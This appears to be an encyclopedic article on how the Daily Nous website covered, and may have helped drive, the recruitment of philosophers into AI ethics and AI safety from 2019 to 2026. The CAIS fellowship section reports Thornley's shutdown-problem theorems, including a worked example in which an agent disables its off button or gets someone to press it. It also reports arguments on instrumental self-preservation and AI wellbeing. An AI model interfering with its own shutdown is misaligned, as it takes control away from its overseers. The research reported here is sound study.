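# Daily Nous and the recruitment of philosophers to AI ethics and AI safety

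## What Daily Nous is and how it first covered AI ethics

Daily Nous is a website of news and discussion for professional philosophers. Justin Weinberg, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, started it on 7 March 2014 and still edits it. It covers the profession as much as the ideas, including punishments for misconduct, attacks on the study of philosophy and current debates. It also announces fellowships, prizes, grants, research centres and jobs. Around 2019 and 2020 a few of these began to concern artificial intelligence, and by 2026 there were enough to call it a hiring boom. Weinberg reported on the change as it happened. It is less clear whether his posts also helped cause it, because donors, universities and AI companies had their own reasons to want philosophers.

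In Daily Nous' *Comments Policy*, Weinberg describes the site as a space for philosophers, academics, students and "other interested parties". Its reach is hard to measure. In a fifth-anniversary post in Daily Nous (2019), Weinberg said he had "thousands" of readers on the day a piece goes up. Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates web traffic, ranked the site 145,926th in the world in October 2025. PhilJobs, the main listing of academic philosophy jobs in the English-speaking world, ranked 209,514th, with an estimated 247,100 visits that month. These ranks don't count readers, but they suggest that Daily Nous draws traffic of at least the same order as PhilJobs.

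### How an opportunity reaches readers

Daily Nous usually tells readers about opportunities through announcements, which are posts reporting that a fellowship, prize, grant, centre, job or conference exists. People suggest stories to Weinberg at all hours, but he wrote in Daily Nous in 2019 that "only a tiny fraction" get a post. In a message collected under Daily Nous' *Site Issues*, he explained that other considerations can count against running a newsworthy story. So one academic, who also has courses to teach and a book to finish, decides which opportunities Daily Nous announces.

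Weinberg also publishes guest posts by other philosophers, usually with a short introduction, and may pin one to the top of the homepage for a few days. He keeps a running list of links, the *Heap of Links*, which holds the 2,000 most recent. The newest 30 appear in the sidebar of other pages, and he occasionally collects about seven into a "Mini-Heap" post. Readers can comment on most posts, subject to moderation, so a funder whose programme appears there may face questions from the people it hopes to attract.

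Advertisements differ from announcements because the sponsor pays for the space. In the 2019 anniversary post, Weinberg thanked forty institutions for advertising, including university presses, philosophy departments, the American Philosophical Association and two foundations that fund philosophers, the John Templeton Foundation and the Marc Sanders Foundation. The same organization can therefore advertise on the site and also be the subject of an announcement. The difference matters when judging influence, because an announcement reflects an editor's view of what the profession should know rather than a sponsor's budget.

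Other outlets carry much the same news. On PhilJobs, employers fill in a form with the deadline, the type of post and the area of specialization (AOS), which is the research field they want. Philos-L, an email list run from the University of Liverpool, circulates subscribers' notices of events, calls for papers and vacancies. The closest rival is Leiter Reports, a blog the philosopher Brian Leiter has run since 2003. Weinberg set up Daily Nous as an alternative to it. Leiter Reports' *Advertising update* (2026) put the blog's traffic at about 275,000 page views a month and the price of a top advertising slot at $550. Leiter has long sold space to hiring departments and conference organisers, as Leiter Reports' *Advertising on this Blog…Again* (2007) shows. In Leiter Reports' *The Metaethics Workshop Formerly in Madison Is Moving to Chapel Hill* (2015), he said he does not usually post conference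 announcements. A conference organiser would probably have to pay for a mention there, but might get one on Daily Nous as news.

### AI ethics and AI safety around 2020

AI ethics is the study of moral questions about how people build and use AI, such as fairness, privacy and accountability. AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems, and the kind that philosophers were later recruited to work on deals mostly with advanced systems that might cause a catastrophe. There is no sharp boundary between the two fields, and Matthew Liao's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2020) covers both. *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Symons 2025) describes the collection's seventeen essays as falling into four parts, on making machines behave ethically, AI in the next few years, what superintelligence (AI far more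 capable than people) might eventually bring, and whether an AI could be conscious or have moral standing.

AI safety and AI ethics were easier to tell apart by their funding than by their questions, and Oxford's philosophy faculty received both kinds of funding. In 2018 its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to the effective altruism movement. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, this was the largest donation in the faculty's history. A year later a financier with no such ties gave the university a much larger sum, part of which went to a new institute. Its stated topics were face recognition, voter profiling, brain–machine interfaces, weaponised drones and the effect of AI on jobs. These problems involved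 technology that already existed or was close at hand, and a philosopher could work on them without holding any view about superintelligence.

### Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

On 19 June 2019 Oxford announced a gift of £150 million from Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder and chief executive of the private equity firm Blackstone. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* described it as the largest single donation to the university since the Renaissance. The gift was to create a whole Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, not just to fund AI ethics. The University of Oxford's *Stephen A Schwarzman Centre* lists its contents as English, history, linguistics, languages, music, philosophy and theology, along with a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat film auditorium. The Institute for Ethics in AI would also be in the building, but it was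 unusual because it would belong to the Faculty of Philosophy and hire philosophers.

The university recruited through PhilJobs, as is usual for philosophy posts. It posted *Ethics in AI Institute Director* on 3 December 2019, with a deadline of 15 January 2020, and asked for a strong publication record in the ethics of AI. *Associate Professorship (or Professorship) in Philosophy* advertised a permanent post tied to Hertford College. The area of specialization was ethics, and candidates needed only research interests "relevant to the activities" of the institute, so moral philosophers who were not known for work on AI could apply.

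In 2020 the university presented its first team, seven philosophers in all. The University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI* names five of them:

- John Tasioulas, the director, came from King's College London, with a background in moral and legal philosophy and human rights.
- Carissa Véliz, who was already at Oxford and had a book on privacy about to appear, became an associate professor at Hertford College.
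- Milo Phillips-Brown came from MIT to an associate professorship at Jesus College.
- Carina Prunkl and Ted Lechterman joined as postdoctoral fellows, Lechterman from the Hertie School in Berlin and Prunkl from the Future of Humanity Institute.

The other two were doctoral students. Prunkl's move is a small sign that people crossed between the two fields even where the funding was separate.

Daily Nous ran the story on 11 September 2020. Its opening sentence listed the jobs by rank (three professors, two postdoctoral fellows and two graduate students) and labelled each one "philosophy". Birkbeck's *Oxford Launches Institute for Ethics in AI with Team of Philosophers* reproduces the headline and that sentence on the London college's website, with a link to the original post. Oxford had already chosen all seven people by the time the story ran, so the post cannot have steered any of them into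 AI ethics. At most, other philosophers could have learned from it that a leading faculty now treated the subject as worth permanent professorships.

A large part of what Oxford offered was permanent jobs. In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), the institute's director said its members did not depend on "soft money" (temporary grant funding) but held established positions that made them "genuine peers" of Oxford's other philosophers. By then the institute had filled three of five planned professorships and was advertising the next, for a moral philosopher. Tasioulas added that the field was still young and that the institute tried not to be too prescriptive about what it asked for. Schwarzman gave a further £25 million in 2022 and £10 million in 2023, according to The London Magazine, bringing the total to £185 million. The Institute for Ethics in AI has since moved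 into the finished centre. It also initially housed the Human-Centered AI Lab, as Daily Nous reported in *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024).

Philosophers had voiced doubts from the start, some of them on the rival site Leiter Reports. Its post *150 million GBP (about U.S. two hundred million) gift for humanities* quoted Alan Thomas, a philosopher at York, who said the ethics of AI was "about as complex as the ethics of pencils", which he summed up as not stabbing people with them. He advised following the money. Leiter thought it unclear where the money was going and guessed that most of it would pay for the building.

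Thomas complained both that the subject has little in it and that philosophers would take it up because someone was paying. TORCH's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, a fuller version of the 2020 release, offers an answer to the first complaint in its argument that science can predict the consequences of an action but cannot determine which goals are worth pursuing or what sacrifices they justify. The second complaint is harder to dismiss. Oxford had wanted a humanities building for more than a decade, but the institute came with Schwarzman's gift, and he had given MIT $350 million for a college of computing the year before.

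A louder objection concerned the donor. In September 2019 critics said in an open letter that the centre would be built with the proceeds of "exploitation and disenfranchisement", and cited Blackstone's record in housing and its links to deforestation in the Amazon. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, counted 42 signatories; the Yale Daily News later counted 94, including 23 members of faculty. The signers wanted Oxford to release the results of its checks on the gift. The university replied that its donations committee had approved Schwarzman after "rigorous due diligence" and that gifts must not influence academic freedom, and Blackstone called the allegations wrong and irresponsible. Jacob (2019) also complained, in *Too Close for Comfort*, that Oxford had announced the gift three days before the end of the academic year without consulting faculty members. Jacob belonged to one of the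 groups that signed the letter, so this is a partisan account, though the university itself said that it had to keep the donation confidential until it was signed. All this is little evidence of what philosophers in particular thought, because the newspapers sorted the signers by status, not discipline, and the one Oxford academic whose criticism the Yale paper quotes is a geographer.

### Embedded ethics

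Oxford put its philosophers in an institute, while another model sends them into computer science classrooms. Daily Nous published a guest post on this model, *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues 2025), on 5 August 2025, the tenth in that summer's series. In it, five philosophers from Northeastern University and two from Harvard describe "embedded ethics", the practice of teaching ethics inside existing computing courses. A philosopher and a computer scientist typically write a module together for one or two class meetings.

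One Northeastern module, for a course on data mining and machine learning, has students compare philosophical accounts of fairness and then turn to the statistical measures that engineers use. These measures can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lender's software flags people likely to default on a loan. In each of two groups, it catches 80% of those who would default and wrongly flags 20% of those who would repay, so by that measure it treats the groups equally. Now suppose 50 people in 100 default in the first group and 20 in 100 in the second. In the first group, the software flags 40 defaulters and 10 people who would have repaid, so 80% of its flags are right. In the second, it flags 16 of each, so only half are right. Making the flags equally reliable would mean giving up the equal error rates. Basl and colleagues report that many computer scientists would like a procedure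 for choosing between such measures, and can see why none is forthcoming.

Most of the post addresses departments and appeals partly to their self-interest. Computing mostly lacks the settled ethical codes and institutions that can leave philosophers little room in medicine and law. The work also brings in money and posts. Harvard's programme began with four modules by a single graduate student and now runs in about 24 courses a year, with as many as four full-time philosophy postdocs at a time. At Northeastern, philosophy and computer science jointly hired two permanent teachers, and a combined major in the two subjects has more than 200 students, though Basl and colleagues do not credit the modules directly for that. It is less clear how well the teaching works. The abstract of a 2023 study of Northeastern's modules, listed on PhilPeople, reports positive results but says the approach's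 popularity had grown faster than the evidence for it.

The post also claims that, over the past decade, demand for specialists in the ethics of AI within philosophy departments "has surged" and joint appointments with computer science have become increasingly common. It gives no figures, and its writers run programmes that benefit from the demand, but they have also watched the hiring closely, and they write as if their readers had already noticed the surge. They trace the spread of embedded ethics to Harvard's pilot, to grants from the Mozilla Foundation and the US National Science Foundation, and to universities acting on their own. Daily Nous brought the model to an audience of people who might copy it. Two of the seven comments came from readers in Nebraska and Karlsruhe who were already doing something similar, and one of them proposed starting a list of such programmes. Several of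 the other comments were about the illustrations, which Weinberg had credited to ChatGPT and Photoshop.

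## 2022 and 2023: AI safety funders look for philosophers

At the end of 2022 Weinberg told his readers that philosophers were paying too little attention to AI. Daily Nous' *We're Not Ready for the AI on the Horizon* was about large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. He expected many readers to have heard of OpenAI's GPT-3, but pointed out that dozens of these models already existed. Nobody could foresee everything people would do with them, and even researchers knew little about what the models could do, how they did it or how well. He found it hard to believe that anyone was prepared.

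His example of people who were trying was a Stanford project, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. Fifty researchers ran 30 models through a common set of tests and scored them on seven measures, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity. Before the project, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of its core tasks, and some prominent models had no task in common, which made them hard to compare. The project raised that average to 96%. One of the researchers was a philosopher, Thomas Icard, who worked mainly on how to test the models' reasoning.

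Weinberg then wrote that language models raise questions in the philosophy of science, logic, ethics, law, aesthetics and several other areas, but that he saw "a mismatch" between the importance of the subject and the attention philosophers gave it. He offered this as an impression, with no count of papers or jobs, and asked readers who worked on AI to post links to their work.

In some of the thirteen comments, readers did as he asked. One linked to a paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. Another, who signed as Gordon, agreed that there was "not a ton" by philosophers and then named several who had written on AI or data, among them Shannon Vallor at Edinburgh, Luciano Floridi at Oxford and Colin Koopman at Oregon. Gordon thought that most of the early work had been on privacy and bias and that epistemology and the philosophy of language had lagged, perhaps because software that handles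 language well was so new. Patrick O'Donnell objected to the idea of evaluating a language model's reasoning because, he argued, machines compute and don't reason. Few of the people best placed to contradict Weinberg did so, though a comment thread is a poor survey.

His readers, at least, were interested in AI. *Philosophy News of 2022* (2023), the site's review of the year, lists language models among the big topics, though the biggest story by far was the discovery of some lost transcripts of Hegel's lectures. A 2020 collection of short essays on GPT-3 was still drawing a lot of traffic. But several of the site's 2022 posts on AI were about teaching. In August it ran a guest post on teaching philosophy in an age of language models, and in October it shared a suggestion that students generate ten essays with GPT-3, pick the best and explain their choice.

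### The Future Fund's prize

About two months before Weinberg's complaint, the Future Fund had approached him looking for philosophers. The fund was a philanthropic group that got most of its money from Samuel Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million, with the largest for arguments that changed its views on AI.

Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) explained that the size of the largest prizes depended on how far an entry moved the probabilities the judges gave to particular claims. The judges gave a 20% chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) by 2043. An entrant who persuaded them to lower this to between 3% and 10%, or raise it to between 45% and 75%, would win $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would win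 $1.5 million. The judges gave a 15% probability to another of the claims, that if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose much of its future potential.

The Future Fund explained that it was using these judgments to direct hundreds of millions of dollars and that outsiders had not examined them enough. Weinberg quoted an email in which the fund told him that philosophers "would be particularly well-equipped" to examine them and that it hoped to reach "the broader philosophy community". Here a funder did use Daily Nous to recruit, but it had decided on the money and the topic before it wrote to him.

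Readers were wary of the contest. Daniel Weltman joked about promising the judges a share of the prize if they adjusted their credences. Heather Douglas linked to an argument that the fund was asking the wrong questions. More seriously, Sam Duncan objected that even essays dismissing the threat would lead people to take it seriously and would crowd out problems like climate change and American health care. He compared Bankman-Fried with the Kochs, whose money has supported libertarian ideas in universities. Duncan's objection would hold even if the judges were fair, because sceptics who entered would still be writing about AI.

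The contest was due to stay open until 23 December, but FTX failed first. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* recounts that the company had suspended withdrawals by 9 November and declared bankruptcy by 11 November. The people managing the Future Fund resigned that week. Nick Beckstead, one of its former staff, added a note to the prize announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. Those who resigned included the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, which urges people to use their money and careers where they will do the most good. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asked what moral philosophers should learn from the affair, given that MacAskill had influenced the direction of Bankman-Fried's career.

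Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran a smaller contest to replace the Future Fund's. It accepted anything first published from 23 September 2022 to the end of May 2023, so people who had written for the Future Fund could enter. It received 135 entries. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, six winners shared $225,000, less than a sixth of what the Future Fund had offered for a single top prize.

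### The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered philosophers paid fellowships rather than a prize. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit founded by Dan Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in machine learning from Berkeley. It posted the job listing, *Research Fellow*, on PhilJobs on 23 August 2022. Two weeks later, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks 2022) advertised the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement.

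CAIS was looking for eight full-time fellows to work in San Francisco from 9 January to 4 August 2023. Philosophy doctoral students and anyone with a doctorate in philosophy, including professors, could apply. Each fellow would get a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing, equivalent to about $140,000 a year, plus travel, student fees, and free lunch and dinner. CAIS moved the deadline to 7 October to fit the philosophy job market and invited selected applicants to a visiting weekend in November. The fellowships lasted only seven months, unlike the permanent posts Oxford had offered, but they were open to any area of specialization and required no experience with AI.

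The Center for AI Safety, an organisation of machine learning researchers, described the concepts of its field as "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and thought philosophers especially fit to clarify them. It named Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who had already helped to build the field. It wanted fellows to do what it called conceptual AI safety research, which uses argument instead of experiment to clarify the ideas that AI safety relies on, such as goal, shutdown or deception. A fellow would find an unclear idea in the existing literature, analyse it, and publish the result so that engineers and policymakers could rethink their plans. The suggested topics included whether AI should follow human values, human intentions or some social process, and whether the standard arguments about existential risk had substantial flaws.

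Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship by recommending a grant of $1,433,000. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) dates the grant to February 2023, a month after the fellowship was due to begin. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Eight fellows at $80,000 each would have cost $640,000, less than half the total.

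The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists work by ten philosophers in its news items: Mitchell Barrington, William D'Alessandro, J. Dmitri Gallow, Simon Goldstein, Jacqueline Harding, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, Nicholas Laskowski, Robert Long (who later went to Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare), Nathaniel Sharadin and Elliott Thornley. At least two already had academic posts, Goldstein at the Australian Catholic University and Kirk-Giannini at Rutgers. Most of the thirteen guest speakers were well-known philosophers, such as Railton, Shelly Kagan, L.A. Paul, Hilary Greaves and Lara Buchak, and four were AI researchers, two of them from DeepMind.

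### What the fellows wrote

CAIS counted eighteen papers by the fellows, which it described at the time as soon to be published. Halfway through the fellowship, the fellows posted drafts of some of them in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers discuss one another's work. They also received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers, and they set up a special issue on AI safety in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited the issue, so CAIS helped choose its contents, but the issue also gave philosophers outside the fellowship a reason to write on the subject.

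Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an AI agent that switches off when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't prevent or try to cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. In *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, a draft from October 2023, he proved that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

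Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, and it values a day's work at 10 and being switched off at 0. If it expects someone to press the off button, it does better by disabling the button, and would give up almost 10 to do so. If the designers raise the value of being switched off to 12, the agent does better by getting someone to press the button. If they set both values at exactly 10, the prospect of a day's work worth 11 makes the agent want to disable the button again. An agent that can rank every pair of outcomes will nearly always rank staying on above or below being switched off, and either way it has a reason to interfere. Thornley also showed that patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares more about later rewards will sacrifice more now to control the button.

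One way out is an agent that has no preference between staying on and switching off, and doesn't acquire one when either option improves a little. Similarly, a person torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician usually won't choose law just because the firm adds $100 to the salary. Some AI safety researchers had thought that capable agents couldn't have such gaps in their preferences, since a series of trades could leave an agent with something worse than it started with. Thornley had disputed this in February 2023, in *There are No Coherence Theorems*. He argued that no theorem shows an agent with gaps must lose out in this way, because it can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The theorems don't settle whether anyone can train a capable AI to have such preferences.

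Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, which they entered in Open Philanthropy's contest and later published in *AI & Society*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to make plans, keep notes and decide what to do next. With older methods, designers had to express a goal as a numerical reward, which might leave out something important. The system might also learn a different goal that earned the same reward in training, and it was hard to see afterwards what it had learned. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents ease all three problems, because people can state the goal in ordinary words and read the agent's plans.

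The argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. It assumes that the agent's written plans match what happens inside the language model, and they may not. Developers have also returned to training agents heavily with rewards, which brings back the old difficulties.

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* provided some of the criticism that CAIS had invited. It used decision theory to examine Bostrom's claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Gallow found support for part of the claim, but not enough to show that catastrophe was the likely outcome.

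Some fellows also questioned the line between AI safety and AI ethics. In July 2023 Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote in the *Boston Globe* that they were worried about both the present and the future of AI. They developed this idea in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), proposing that any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. On that definition, research on bias or privacy belongs to the field as much as research on runaway superintelligence, and people should judge each effort on its merits. In 2022, by contrast, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy were both paying for work on catastrophe.

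### A case for AI wellbeing

On 4 July 2023 two of the fellows, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, published a guest post on Daily Nous called "A Case for AI Wellbeing". Daily Nous' *Summer 2023 Guest Post Series* (2023) summarizes it with the line "There are good reasons to think that some AIs today have wellbeing." Only one other post among the twelve listed there was plainly about AI, and it dealt with ChatGPT and teaching. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted a summary of the research on the Effective Altruism Forum, and *AI Wellbeing* acknowledges the fellowship's support. CAIS thus funded work that Daily Nous then presented to the profession, though Weinberg chose the post as one of a varied summer series.

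Something has wellbeing if its life can go well or badly. Some philosophers think pleasure makes a life go well, others think getting what one wants does, and others give a list of goods such as knowledge and achievement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from language agents, which store information about their surroundings and act on it to reach their goals. According to several leading theories of the mind, states that play these roles in producing behaviour are beliefs and desires. If so, some language agents have desires, and if getting what one wants is good for one, things can go better or worse for them.

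Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt there is a good basis for the obvious reply that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing, a view they call the Consciousness Requirement. If satisfied desires are what make a life go well, they think it odd to add that a being must be conscious before its desires count. They also use the example of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that act just like people but have no experiences, and point out that things a person is never conscious of can affect how well that person's life goes. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), the full paper, asks under what conditions an AI system would have wellbeing, a question they say has received little attention.

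Walter Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading, answered them in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, published in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*. He takes up each of these arguments and concludes that none shows consciousness to be unnecessary for welfare. He adds that their view has stranger consequences than the one they reject. The argument from unnoticed harms looks weak. A man whose friends secretly despise him may be worse off without knowing it, but he is conscious, and it doesn't follow that anything could be bad for a being with no experiences. Their case also depends on language agents having real desires. A sceptic could say that an agent with "book a flight" in its notes doesn't want a flight, just as a shopping list doesn't want milk.

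### CAIS after 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had hoped to run the fellowship again if it went well, but its *CAIS Field Building* now lists it among past projects. CAIS kept working on some of the fellows' interests. Its paper *AI Wellbeing* (2026) leaves open whether models are conscious and measures "functional wellbeing", or how far a model behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad. Several separate measures of this agree more closely in larger models, and models act to end bad experiences when they can. Veit's objection still applies, because a model could behave this way and feel nothing.

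From 1 June to 21 August 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a new programme in San Francisco, the *AI and Society Fellowship*, on the effects of advanced AI and the institutions and policies that could help societies respond. It offered academics "institutional space to pivot research agendas", much as the earlier programme had for philosophers. This time CAIS was looking mainly for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations.

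## 2024 to 2026: new centres, larger grants and jobs at AI companies

After 2023, Daily Nous announced funding for philosophers working on AI from a wider range of sources than the AI safety groups behind the CAIS fellowship. The funders now included a science foundation, Switzerland's public research council and a foundation that supports religious projects. The table lists the main grants and centres, with the amounts Daily Nous reported.

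| Project | Led by | Funder | Sum | Mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-Centered AI Lab, Oxford | Philipp Koralus | Cosmos Institute | not given | research and software |
| AI and society training, Northeastern | Katie Creel and John Basl | Sloan Foundation | $400,000, then $580,000 | training |
| AI and norms of inquiry, Purdue | Eamon Duede | Sloan Foundation | $250,000 | research |
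| Artificial cognition, Bern | Matthieu Queloz | Swiss National Science Foundation | 1,619,334 francs (about $2 million) | research |
| AI2050 senior fellowship, Virginia | David Danks | Schmidt Sciences | $1 million | research |
| DELTA network, Notre Dame | Meghan Sullivan | Lilly Endowment | $50.8 million | outreach and education |
| Global Priorities Research Group, LSE | Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas | Good Ventures | $5.3 million | research |
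| Artificial Consciousness Initiative, Toronto | Andrew Lee | Longview Philanthropy | "large grant" | research |

Notre Dame's grant is more than five times the other stated sums combined, so most of the growth comes from a single award. Philosophers also win large grants for other subjects. Only three of the nineteen posts on one page of Daily Nous's "grant" tag are about AI. The rest include $4 million for a civil discourse programme at Buffalo, $3.8 million for work on ageing and loneliness, and $10 million for another of Sullivan's projects, on love.

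### Research grants

The AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded the Cosmos Institute, which pays for Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab. According to Daily Nous, the lab brings philosophers and technologists together to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software. The institute wants AI to expand people's freedom "from the bottom up" and opposes using it to control them from the top down. Koralus, who directs the lab and had recently become Oxford's first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI, said he hoped to produce "a new class of philosopher-technologists".

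Duede's project at Purdue is about how AI changes research. Daily Nous' *Philosopher-Led Project on AI and Evolving Norms of Inquiry* explains that each discipline has its own standards for producing and justifying knowledge, and that the same AI systems are now entering all of them. These systems might enrich the disciplines or make their methods more alike. Duede plans workshops in several fields and a detailed study of mathematicians, to see whether AI changes what they accept as a proof, how they collaborate and which problems they value.

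Queloz, at the University of Bern, will spend five years from 2027 studying the words people use to describe what AI does. Daily Nous' *Large Grant for Artificial Cognition Project* quotes his view that words like "understanding" and "reasoning" are indispensable but inadequate when applied to machines. A hospital, for example, needs to be able to say whether a program understands a scan or has only picked up a quirk of the scanner, because that affects how far doctors should trust it. But "understands" may also suggest that the program has experiences or makes up its own mind. Queloz wants to use what researchers know about the mechanisms inside the models to keep the useful part of such concepts and drop the rest.

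One commenter, Stefania Moore, objected that the conclusion was "already baked in", since the project sets out to describe AI in ways that don't make it sound conscious. The philosopher Patrick Lin replied that this was a reasonable premise and that others were free to study whether AI could be conscious. Lin is right that a project may start from an assumption. By October 2026 there was also funding for research that left the question open, which weakens Moore's complaint.

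That month Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, announced the Toronto and LSE projects. The Toronto project studies what would indicate consciousness in a machine, whether the machine's experiences could be good or bad, and what moral status it would have. It does not assume that AI systems are conscious now or ever will be. The LSE group studies which problems matter most, with an emphasis on "transformative AI", AI that changes society on a very large scale. It will also consider how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings against each other.

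These two are the clearest cases of AI safety in the table. The LSE group deals with the largest-scale effects of advanced AI, and Toronto's agenda includes the "safety risks raised by increasingly capable AI". Their funders are also familiar. Good Ventures had made the grant that supported the CAIS fellowship, and Longview, like Open Philanthropy, has close ties to effective altruism. Duede's and Queloz's projects are about knowledge and concepts, and the Oxford lab focuses mainly on human autonomy. Danks's fellowship comes from a programme on the problems people must solve for AI to have benefited society by 2050, which could include safety but is much broader.

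### Training and outreach

In December 2025 philosophers at Northeastern won two AI grants. Weinberg's *Two Substantial AI-Related Grants for Northeastern University Philosophers* describes the $400,000 grant from the Sloan Foundation, which mostly supports science. The grant went to Creel and Basl, two of the philosophers behind the guest post on embedded ethics, and pays for training as well as research. It supports a summer programme for graduate students and a field school where they meet postdoctoral fellows from two other AI programmes.

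A year later, after Creel had moved to Michigan, Sloan gave them $580,000 more. The summer programme brings about ten doctoral students to Boston each year to work on AI ethics and the philosophy of science of AI, as Weinberg (2026) reported in *Philosophers Win Grant to Continue Philosophy of AI Summer Graduate Training Program*. The programme is small, but it likely takes more people each year than most of the research grants will employ, and its students are still choosing what to specialize in.

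The Notre Dame money is mainly for people outside philosophy. Daily Nous' *Notre Dame AI Ethics Project Wins $50.8 Million Grant* suggests it may be the largest grant ever for a project led by a philosophy professor. It followed a planning grant of $539,000. Sullivan's framework, DELTA (dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency), draws on Christian traditions, but she intends it for people of any faith. The grant will build networks of teachers, pastors and others, run programmes for young adults, and set up hubs in Silicon Valley and the northeastern United States for events and retreats. The description mentions safety only alongside privacy and transparency, as part of an "ethical floor" that Christian institutions should look beyond.

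So the largest grant is a poor measure of how much AI research philosophers are doing. It may affect the profession mainly by showing deans and other philosophers how much money a philosopher can raise with AI as the subject.

### Do donors steer philosophy?

Some readers disliked this. Under the post on Duede's grant, one complained "More AI?" and suggested that the site rename itself Daily AI. Nicolas Delon counted four or five posts about AI among the last fifty, or 8 to 10%, which he thought too few to justify a new name. The first reader replied sarcastically that Socrates had taught philosophers to "chase the money and societal fads".

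*UnKoch my Philosophy Department* (Ciurria 2025) makes a fuller argument against private money in philosophy. It is about the Koch network of conservative and libertarian donors, not AI, but it extends the argument to other corporate-backed centres. Ciurria begins with research on doctors, which has found that even a meal worth less than $20 makes them more likely to prescribe the giver's drugs, and that those who receive more gifts are more likely to believe that gifts don't affect them. Philosophers receive far larger sums and may be just as confident that they are immune.

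Ciurria argues that a donor tilts the profession even if it changes no one's mind and only picks philosophers who already agree with it, because those philosophers can then publish and promote more of their work.

The comparison with doctors is the weaker part of this argument, because researchers can check whether prescriptions rise after a gift, and nobody has a similar measure for philosophy papers. But the argument about selection applies to AI quite well. Good Ventures pays for a group that hires postdocs to study transformative AI, and some of them would probably have worked on something else. It can have this effect without influencing what Mogensen and Thomas think.

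Ciurria also points out that the Koch Foundation had advertised on Daily Nous, and suspects that the site gave an incomplete account of a disputed hire at Bowling Green State University, whose philosophers had Koch funding. But Daily Nous reported the complaints about that hire, and an editor set on protecting an advertiser would have left them out.

These donors want different things, which is a good reply to the charge that donors are buying particular conclusions. The Cosmos Institute distrusts control from above. Lilly is paying for a framework with Christian roots, while Good Ventures supports a general inquiry into which problems matter most. The Swiss project tries to remove assumptions about experience from the way people talk about AI, while the Toronto project takes seriously the possibility that AI might have experiences. A philosopher who works on AI and disagrees with one funder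 can apply to another.

The reply doesn't help someone who works on Aristotle or the philosophy of mathematics. The funders disagree about AI, but all of them pay people to think about it, which was Sam Duncan's complaint about the Future Fund's prize in 2022. Whether this is bad depends on how much attention AI would deserve if nobody were paying. Another commenter on Duede's grant argued that AI has serious implications for philosophy whether philosophers like it or not. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the current level of funding is appropriate.

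### Weinberg's list of philosophers at AI organizations

On 17 March 2026 Weinberg asked how much non-academic work AI had created for people with philosophical training, and answered with names. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) started with twelve people, whom he gathered with help from the philosopher Seth Lazar:

- Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.
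- Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas worked at Google DeepMind. A reader had pointed Weinberg to a paper by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh in 2022, when he complained that philosophers were neglecting AI.
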